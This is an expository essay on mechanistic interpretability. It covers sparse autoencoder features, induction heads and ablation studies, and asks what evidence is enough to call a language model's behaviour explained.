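# Circuits, labelled features and the standard for calling a language model's behaviour explained

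## Circuits, features and what an explanation has to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it, rather than from its inputs and outputs alone. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its best-known early results on these models were circuits. A researcher picked one behaviour, found the internal parts responsible, and described how those parts produce it. The usual example is induction heads, parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. From 2023 much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into thousands or millions of "features", each with a short label in words. A researcher can match a feature to a behaviour without tracing how the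 network produces that behaviour. Whether this shift lowered the standard for calling a behaviour explained depends on what each kind of evidence can establish.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is an activation.

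In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not overwrite the activation. It computes something and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_{\ell}$ is the activation after the attention part has added its output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The activation at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts, so researchers can examine what each part contributed.

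The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens up to that point and brings in information from the ones with large weights. Heads carry information from one position to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. The MLP expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each and compresses the list again.

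A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. A behaviour is a regularity in the model's outputs stated precisely enough to measure, for instance how strongly a model prefers the right name to a wrong one across a set of sentences.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons in image-recognition networks have a single clear meaning, such as a neuron that responds to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, even though neurons look like the natural units to explain. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context.

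The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training small networks to squeeze five invented properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two directions in each pair opposite each other. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so the overlap seldom causes errors. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially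 with *n*, so large spaces can hold many more properties with little overlap.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a search in real language models for neurons that react to a compound such as "social security" but not to either word in other pairings. The search found many neurons that distinguished the compound from those other pairings almost perfectly. These neurons also fired on plenty of unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on the compound. Adding up the activations of several such neurons can still single out the compound, because they respond to different unrelated text.

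A neuron can respond to more than one property even without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if two properties lie on perpendicular directions and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties although the directions don't overlap. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis. With or without superposition, the directions worth reading need not line up with the neurons.

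### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that does this. Researchers collect activations from one place in a language model and train the autoencoder to rebuild each of them from a few active units. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to the model Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million units, give the equations. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes the value of unit $i$ as

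$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

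The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active units, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate.

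A unit of the autoencoder, together with its direction, is called a feature, or a "latent" in some papers. Elhage and colleagues had earlier used "feature" to mean a property that the language model itself represents. An autoencoder feature is at best an estimate of such a property.

A small example that can be worked by hand shows how the estimate can go wrong. Each activation is two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Shi and colleagues use this arrangement. In this example, the directions stand for French, law and computer code, the encoder uses the same three directions with no constants, and λ is 0.1. A French text at strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0.

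| What the text contains | Activation | Feature values (French, law, code) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| French at 2, law at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The result is right for the French text. For the French legal text, the law feature stays at zero, so anyone reading the list of active features would conclude only that the text was French. The values 2 and 1 would have rebuilt that activation exactly, at a loss of 0.30, but this encoder does not find them. In the last row, the three directions cancel, so the activation is the same as for a text with none of the properties, and the autoencoder achieves a perfect loss with a completely wrong description. Good reconstruction is evidence about the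 activations, but does not by itself show that the features are correct.

The penalty also distorts values a little even when the right feature is active. In the first row, a value of 1.95 would give a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the loss at the true value of 2. A later design, the top-k autoencoder, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest units for each activation.

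Training produces units that have numbers but no names. To label a unit, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. The resulting dictionary is just one possible set of coordinates. Zhao notes, for instance, that if two properties always occur together in the training text, no method relying on reconstruction alone can separate them without further assumptions.

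### Four ways of testing a part

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. For example, a probe trained on activations from French and non-French texts learns a weighted sum of the activations that distinguishes the two. High accuracy shows that a later layer could extract the same information with equally simple arithmetic, but not that any layer does.

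In ablation, experimenters remove a part's contribution and measure what changes. They replace the part's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and the results can depend on which they choose. In the version called activation patching, they can also copy a value from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not, to see whether the behaviour appears.

In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, or fixes the feature at a chosen value, and looks at what the model then writes. A clear effect shows that the direction can change the output, though perhaps through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

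Attribution estimates the effect of changing each part of a network without running the experiment. It multiplies the gradient of an output with respect to each part by the change in that part. One backward pass gives the gradients for thousands of parts at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with each part, so it can fail for large changes.

### Five questions for an explanation

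Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that these tools answer different questions and that researchers have been tempted to take an answer to one as an answer to the next. They separate information that is present from information that is in use, causal relevance from causal role, and the roles of single parts from their organisation. Those distinctions give four questions, to which one should add a fifth about what the account omits:

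1. Is the information present in the activations?
2. Does the model use it to produce the behaviour?
3. What does the part that carries it do?
4. How do the parts fit together?
5. How much of the behaviour does the account leave out?

Suppose a model continues French text in French, and an autoencoder has a feature labelled "French". The feature's activity on French text shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode the category of a seen object from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters. Nor does a weak probe result prove that information is absent. In an example from Shi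 and colleagues, a network stores two rare properties in a single number, as the difference between them. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but no linear probe captures more than half the variance of either.

If ablating the feature makes the French continuations worse, the model was using it, but the result doesn't show what for. The feature might register that the text so far is French, raise the probability of French words, or lower that of English ones. The same ablation score is consistent with all three. Hu and colleagues give a biological example from the zebra finch. Silencing one region of the bird's brain stops its song at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so its effect was a misleading guide to what the region itself does. Similarly, when an experimenter removes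 an attention head from a language model, later parts partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. To establish a feature's role, a researcher has to specify in advance what operation it performs, and predict where the effect of an intervention should appear and what should stay unchanged.

You can know what each part of a system does without knowing how the parts are arranged. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area are active. When experimenters silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period before the movement. Each half could hold the plan and restore the other, which no list of what individual neurons respond to would have revealed.

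Hu and colleagues draw their larger warning from the history of selective neurons. Neuroscientists found cells that respond to faces and at first offered them as the answer to how the brain represents objects. They then turned to information that many cells carry jointly. In a later experiment on the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the details of a task from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons, which showed how much a search for selective cells can miss. Lesions and electrical stimulation did show that face cells matter for seeing faces, but researchers still had to work out what the cells compute and how other regions use them. Research on image-recognition networks followed much the same course. Researchers found units that respond to recognisable objects, and later found that this selectivity poorly predicted a unit's importance to the task,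 although some of the units did have causal effects.

A labelled feature is a selective unit in new coordinates, so the warning about selectivity applies to it too. If anything, it applies more strongly, because someone studying a network can record every activation, rerun the same input and edit any part, and so has less reason than a neuroscientist to stop at selectivity.

The question about omissions comes from Barez and colleagues rather than Hu and colleagues, whose fifth principle concerns what stays constant when one retrains or enlarges a model. Barez and colleagues list "completeness" among their criteria, meaning the share of a behaviour that the identified parts account for, and they put the typical figure for a circuit at 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Zhao describes a direct test, which is to replace everything outside the account with baseline values and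 see whether the behaviour persists. The result holds only for the measure and inputs tested, and an account that does well on average can miss a pathway that matters on rare prompts. But without such a figure, readers cannot tell a correct description of one minor pathway from an explanation of the whole behaviour.

Shi and colleagues grade claims on a similar scale with six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder beats a guess made without the activations. At the highest, the account predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it. They caution that the levels are not cumulative. For example, replacing an activation with its reconstruction may preserve the model's output even though the original computation runs differently.

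### Two ways a standard can fall

The claim that the standard fell could mean that authors demanded less evidence of themselves before calling a behaviour explained, or that authors claimed little and readers still accepted it as an explanation. Testing the first reading means comparing a paper's experiments with its own claims, while testing the second means comparing those claims with what other people made of them. Templeton and colleagues, for example, warned against reading too much into the mere existence of features related to deception, so a reader who took those features as an account of how the model deceives went beyond the paper's claims. Barez and colleagues describe an incentive that could affect both authors and readers. Researchers often demonstrate that people can understand a method's output while paying less attention to whether it matches the mechanism, which favours persuasive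 explanations over faithful ones.

The stated standard for a mechanistic explanation has not changed much, though practice may have. Zhao's July 2026 definition requires an explanation to identify particular parts, assemble them into a circuit, predict new examples and hold up under interventions. Neither a probe nor a label is enough on its own.

Neither reading can be tested without a stated behaviour and a stated range of inputs. To use Zhao's example, an account of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not explain how it answers factual questions. If a circuit study names its family of prompts, critics can judge how much of the behaviour on those prompts it leaves out. A dictionary of features learned from general text may not name any behaviour, which is a failing only if someone offers the dictionary as an explanation. Comparing explanations from different years is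 also risky, because the models changed along with the methods. A partial account of a commercial model may be thinner than a full account of a two-layer network because the model was harder to explain or because the work was less rigorous, and we can tell which only if the behaviour and the inputs are held fixed.

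## Induction heads: reverse engineering and knock-out experiments

Induction heads are known as a mechanism that researchers have traced from start to finish, and in the smallest models this is mostly true. In large models, researchers still disagree about how much the heads account for, partly because they have measured two different behaviours under the name "in-context learning".

### How two heads complete a name

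Suppose a model's input includes "Mr. Dursley was the director of a firm called Grunnings" and ends, a few sentences later, with "Mrs. Durs". The model receives "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so the correct next token is "ley". A model can predict this even if the surname never appeared in its training data, because the full name appears earlier in the input.

An attention head turns the activation at each position into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight it places on position $j$ when working on position $i$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

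$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and adds the product to the activation at $i$.

Completing the name takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At the first "ley", it adds information to the activation that the preceding token was "urs". In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "urs" encodes the current token, while its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches the key at the first "ley", and the head puts most of its attention weight on that position. The value there encodes "ley", which the head copies forward, raising the probability of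 "ley" as the next token.

A single layer can't do this because the key at "ley" would contain nothing about the token before it, so the query "urs" would have nothing to match. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, because it doesn't depend on which tokens they are.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that their team at the AI company Anthropic had found this pair of heads a year earlier, in models with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. These models were small enough for the team to work from the weights, which showed that the induction head's keys depended on the previous-token head's output and that the induction head raised the probability of whatever token it attended to. From this, the team could predict what the head would do without running it on any text.

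### The larger claim

The 2022 paper went beyond copying and hypothesised that induction heads, or heads that work in a similar but looser way, carry out most in-context learning in large models.

In-context learning can mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model has to complete a new case, or it can mean that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues used the second meaning because it did not depend on a choice of tasks. Their in-context learning score compares the loss at token 500 with the loss at token 50, averaged over many texts. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. After training, the loss was about 0.4 lower at token 500 than at token 50. Since $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.5, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much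 probability at the later position.

They also changed the definition of an induction head, because they could not read the mechanism from the weights in models with MLPs. The new definition is based on how a head behaves on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). In a large model, then, the label describes a head's behaviour on this test and does not establish that a previous-token head supplies its keys.

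The team studied 34 transformers over the course of training, with more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and gave six arguments. The first was about timing. In every model with more than one layer, the gap in loss between early and late tokens was below 0.15 until roughly 2.5 billion tokens into training, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. But both changes could have happened because the models were learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together. The team also had only about 15 snapshots from the training of each large model, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence for those models.

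The second argument came from an experiment on the architecture. The team let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change the key at "ley" contains some of "urs" without any help from a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, now developed it, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The result shows that this matching ability is enough to produce the jump in a small model. A large model could still rely on other mechanisms as well.

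The ablations were the strongest evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score disappeared. The web version of the paper also reports that removing most other heads raised the score. The researchers suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for the context to help with, so the score can rise even as the model gets worse. In small models with MLPs, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret when MLPs process its output. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, where the computation needed for a complete set grows faster than the size of the model.

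The remaining arguments supported extending the claim to large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that passed the copying test also performed more abstract tasks. When a sentence was repeated in another language, one head attended to the matching word. Another was given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", and put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. The paper also argued that the known mechanism would extend naturally to approximate matches, and that the measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones.

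That smoothness could also reflect a limit of the score. The score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, because the larger model gained nearly all its advantage within the first few tokens. A measure that rates those two models about equal must miss much of what people mean by in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for two claims about each kind of model: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, they rated it as causal for both claims, but strong for the first and only medium for the second. For large models, they rated it as medium for both claims, with correlational and partly mechanistic evidence for the first and purely correlational evidence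 for the second.

They published partly because they expected such indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted reporting it to be a norm, even when it was inconclusive. This norm allows hypotheses to be published on weaker evidence without reducing the evidence needed to call them established, provided that later readers cite the grades given to the evidence along with the claims.

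### Testing the textbook account

Ablation shows that the induction heads matter, but the two-head explanation also includes claims about where their queries, keys and values come from. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested those claims in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, using a method it calls causal scrubbing. The experimenters write down which inputs to each part of the model should matter, then replace every other input with its value on an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

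The experimenters picked out words after which copying tends to help, and scored the model only on the tokens that followed them. The intact model's loss was 0.160. When they fed the two induction heads a different text, it rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution on these tokens, and the experimenters tested how much of it each account could restore.

In the textbook account, queries come only from the current token, keys only from the previous-token head looking one position back, and values only from the token at the attended position. The experimenters tested these claims separately and then together. The losses in the last column follow from the percentages. For example, the textbook account's loss is 0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053 = 0.194.

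| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads running normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
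| Treats three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

The textbook account did worst on the induction heads' queries, which depended on more than the current token. In the Dursley example, the two preceding tokens, "D" and "urs", both match the earlier occurrence. Three first-layer heads also attended to earlier copies of the current token. Their attention patterns varied a lot from text to text, so replacing them with patterns from another text hurt performance, even though the heads' contribution was simple.

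The experimenters preferred the account that restored 86 per cent to the one that restored 91. The 91 per cent account leaves four heads running on the real text, which shows only that something in those heads matters. The 86 per cent account specifies what three of them do. When a first-layer head attends to copies of the current token, it reads the same vector from each, so its output is the same as if it had read only the current position. The account therefore replaces those heads with ones that attend only to the current position. It includes more claims that could have turned out false, though the loss is about 0.002 higher. A refinement that let the previous-token head behave differently around certain quotation marks and short words raised the figure to 89 per cent.

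In every row, the combined figure is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate figures. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Errors in the parts compound, so three partly correct claims can make a poor account. A study that checked only the values would have reported 90 per cent for the same account.

The heads did attend to the right token and copy it, so they can still be called induction heads despite the restoration of 35 per cent. When Redwood's researchers asked some of the researchers who wrote the 2022 paper to guess that figure, their guesses were roughly right. These specialists already knew that the diagram was a simplification, but a reader who had seen only the diagram would not.

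### Which heads drive few-shot learning?

By 2025 induction heads had become the prevailing explanation of few-shot learning, a behaviour that the 2022 score did not measure. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with a rival explanation, function vector heads. Other researchers had found these heads, whose output seems to encode which task the examples demonstrate. If one averages that output over prompts that ask for antonyms and inserts the average, called a function vector, into a prompt with no examples, the model tends to produce an antonym.

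To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that countries, say, appeared next to the wrong capitals. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task, and scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They scored induction heads by how much attention the heads paid to the right token in repeated random sequences.

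They did this in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and compared the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. In seven models no head was on both lists. But the scores were related, and function vector heads typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top tenth of induction heads therefore also removes many function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2 per cent of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

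Without the control, removing either kind of head reduced few-shot accuracy, and removing function vector heads reduced it more. With the control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it a lot. Removing induction heads had the larger effect on the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues' causal evidence came from small models and the loss measure, so both sets of results can be right.

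Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations at 3 billion parameters and found the same split. They tested a standard model, one that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and one that applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more, and removing induction heads hurt the loss difference more. The grown and looped models relied more on their induction heads than the standard model, so a mechanism's importance can depend on how the model was built as well as on its size.

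Their measurements at each position also show that the loss difference captures only how the damage from an ablation changes with position. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at nearly all positions after the early ones, while the damage from removing induction heads grew along the text. If an ablation adds 0.3 to the loss at both token 50 and token 500, the difference between the two losses stays the same. In the standard model with 9 per cent of heads ablated, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens.

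In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had measured few-shot accuracy in two large models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, so their conclusion is harder to reconcile with Yin and Steinhardt's. In one task the model had to say whether four letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and answer with the made-up labels "Foo" and "Bar". With ten examples, Llama's accuracy was 91.3 per cent. Ablating the 1 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, reduced it to 59.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9 per cent. On ordinary language tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones, ablating the top heads also removed much of the benefit of examples, except in hate-speech detection with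 Llama.

They then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. On the letter task, accuracy fell to 65.3 per cent, nearly as far as with full ablation. Blocking one pattern of attention gives better evidence of what a head does than removing the head. But in these prompts every label follows a colon, and the model also has to answer after a colon, so the block stopped the affected heads from reading any of the labels when the model answered. That would also disable a head that used the labels to work out the task.

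Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier studies, including this one, did not separate induction heads from function vector heads. That probably accounts for some of the conflict, but the tasks may account for more. "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt, so the model has to get its answer from the examples, and induction heads are well suited to that. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks need an answer that is not in the prompt. The obvious way to measure how much each explanation contributes would be to run the ablation that spares function vector heads on Crosbie and Shutova's models and tasks, but nobody has done this. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that ablating one mechanism cannot show that it is the only one at work.

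### Removing induction from training

A model may need induction heads during training in order to learn something else, and ablating the finished model does not test this. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

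Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7 per cent of the tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent below that of an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

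The new model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers the model has to generate rather than copy, such as naming a country's capital, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the new model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1, so the ordinary model had been getting some of its answers by copying. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training, and the new one still developed function vector heads, but it never went through the sudden transition that was central to the 2022 paper's argument.

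The loss measure, which is the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 on ordinary text, gave a different result. It jumped early in the ordinary model and got worse during training in the new one. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed it only on tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too, which showed that the measure had mostly been tracking copying. The accuracies are low and the main comparison rests on one training run for each model, but two further seeds and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

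In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) ran the opposite experiment and tried to encourage induction. They added short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, keeping computation equal. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. In the largest, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and higher peaks. The extra copying did not consistently improve few-shot learning at any size.

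Sabry and Belz also ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. In the largest models, this reduced few-shot performance by 19.5 per cent after training on natural text alone and by 14.5 per cent after training with the copied sequences. Ablating random heads reduced it by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent respectively. They conclude that a mechanism can be easy to detect without being "load-bearing", meaning necessary for the behaviour. The comparisons are noisy, since ablating random heads in the smallest natural-text model improved its performance by 17 per cent, and the experiment did not exclude function vector heads from ablation. Even so, the internal signature was not a reliable guide to how much the model depended on it, and the same can be true of a labelled feature.

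### How well the account explains small and large models

For copying in a two-layer attention-only model, there is good evidence on all five questions. The weights show that information about preceding tokens is present and where it goes, and ablation shows that the model uses it. The description of each head's role was specific enough to predict its behaviour on random sequences, which resemble nothing in the training text. Tests of how the parts fit together, using causal scrubbing, showed that the simple version was inadequate and led to a better one that omits 11 to 14 per cent of the heads' contribution. That figure applies to tokens chosen because copying helps on them, and the accounts restored less when tested on all tokens.

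Even copying is less well understood in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion stayed above it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the improvement that models get from repeated text. Ablating more heads soon makes the result hard to interpret. In one model with 1,024 heads, 443 were in the group associated with induction. The control group, drawn from the same layers, had to share 222 of those 443 heads, and ablating the control group removed 90.5 per cent of the improvement.

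An experiment on architecture gives better evidence that the function of induction heads is to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component that copies from the context. These models copied better than standard models but developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models.

The function of any particular head in a large model is less certain, because most studies identify induction heads by their attention alone. A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, not what it writes. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying, six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that the heads they study qualify as induction heads only by this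 behavioural test.

The two-head arrangement may also differ between models. Olsson and colleagues found signs of a different one in GPT-2, where an earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, "ley". Both arrangements produce the same output and the same score on the repeated-sequence test, so a researcher can't tell from the test alone which one a model uses.

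On the evidence so far, induction heads do not explain few-shot learning in large models, except perhaps on tasks where the model can find its answer in the prompt. There is stronger evidence that the model uses the information in function vector heads, but researchers know less about how these heads work than they knew about induction heads in 2021. They can extract the vector and show that it triggers the task, but have not traced how the heads compute it from the examples or how later layers turn it into an answer. The category may also be too coarse. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), which covers three models and two families of rules, divides the heads into "writers" and "cancellers". If the two work against each other, the change in accuracy from ablating them together reflects only their net effect and understates what each does.

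## Single features: which ones are active and which ones matter

A feature belongs to the autoencoder, a separate network from the language model, so it could pick out a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Researchers therefore have to show that the model depends on what the feature picks out. This differs from removing an attention head, which is part of the model, so removing it removes something the model computes.

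### What the method's authors asked for

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They wrote that decomposing a layer into features is useful for interpreting a network if three conditions hold. First, researchers must be able to say when each feature is active, and their descriptions must hold on varied text. Second, they must be able to say how changing a feature affects later computation, and that effect must fit with when the feature is active. Third, the features together must account for a significant part of what the layer does.

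These conditions correspond to most of the five questions, including the one about omissions, and a label alone would not have met them. None of them covers how the parts fit together, because Bricken and colleagues treated the features as a starting point for tracing circuits.

The researchers looked most closely at a few features they had picked for being easy to analyse. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active, so the feature is specific to Arabic script. It is less sensitive, meaning that it is sometimes inactive when the script is present. On several instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), a different feature was active instead. The researchers also checked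 that no single neuron responded in the same way and that a second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature.

Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Fixing it at the highest value seen in real text, with the numbers from 1 to 10 as the prompt, made the model write Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

The autoencoder trains only on the model's activations, not on what later parts of the model do with them. A feature could therefore respond to Arabic text and have no effect on the output, or an unrelated one. Bricken and colleagues argue that when a feature's effect matches what it responds to, the feature reflects something about the network and not just a pattern in the text.

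"Towards Monosemanticity" judged how much of the layer its features explain by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction. The paper calls this the question it was least able to answer.

Some of this was easier because the model had only one layer, so doubling a feature's activity roughly doubled its effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues admitted that in larger models, the belief that strong activity means a large effect rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments.

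### Specificity and influence in Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that, for the features they examined in Claude 3 Sonnet, the concept is reliably present when the feature is active (specificity) and changing the feature has a relevant effect on what the model writes (influence on behaviour). They no longer tried to establish sensitivity, because they had no unbiased way of generating text about an abstract concept. This omission matters for explaining a behaviour, since a feature that is inactive in half the cases cannot account for those cases.

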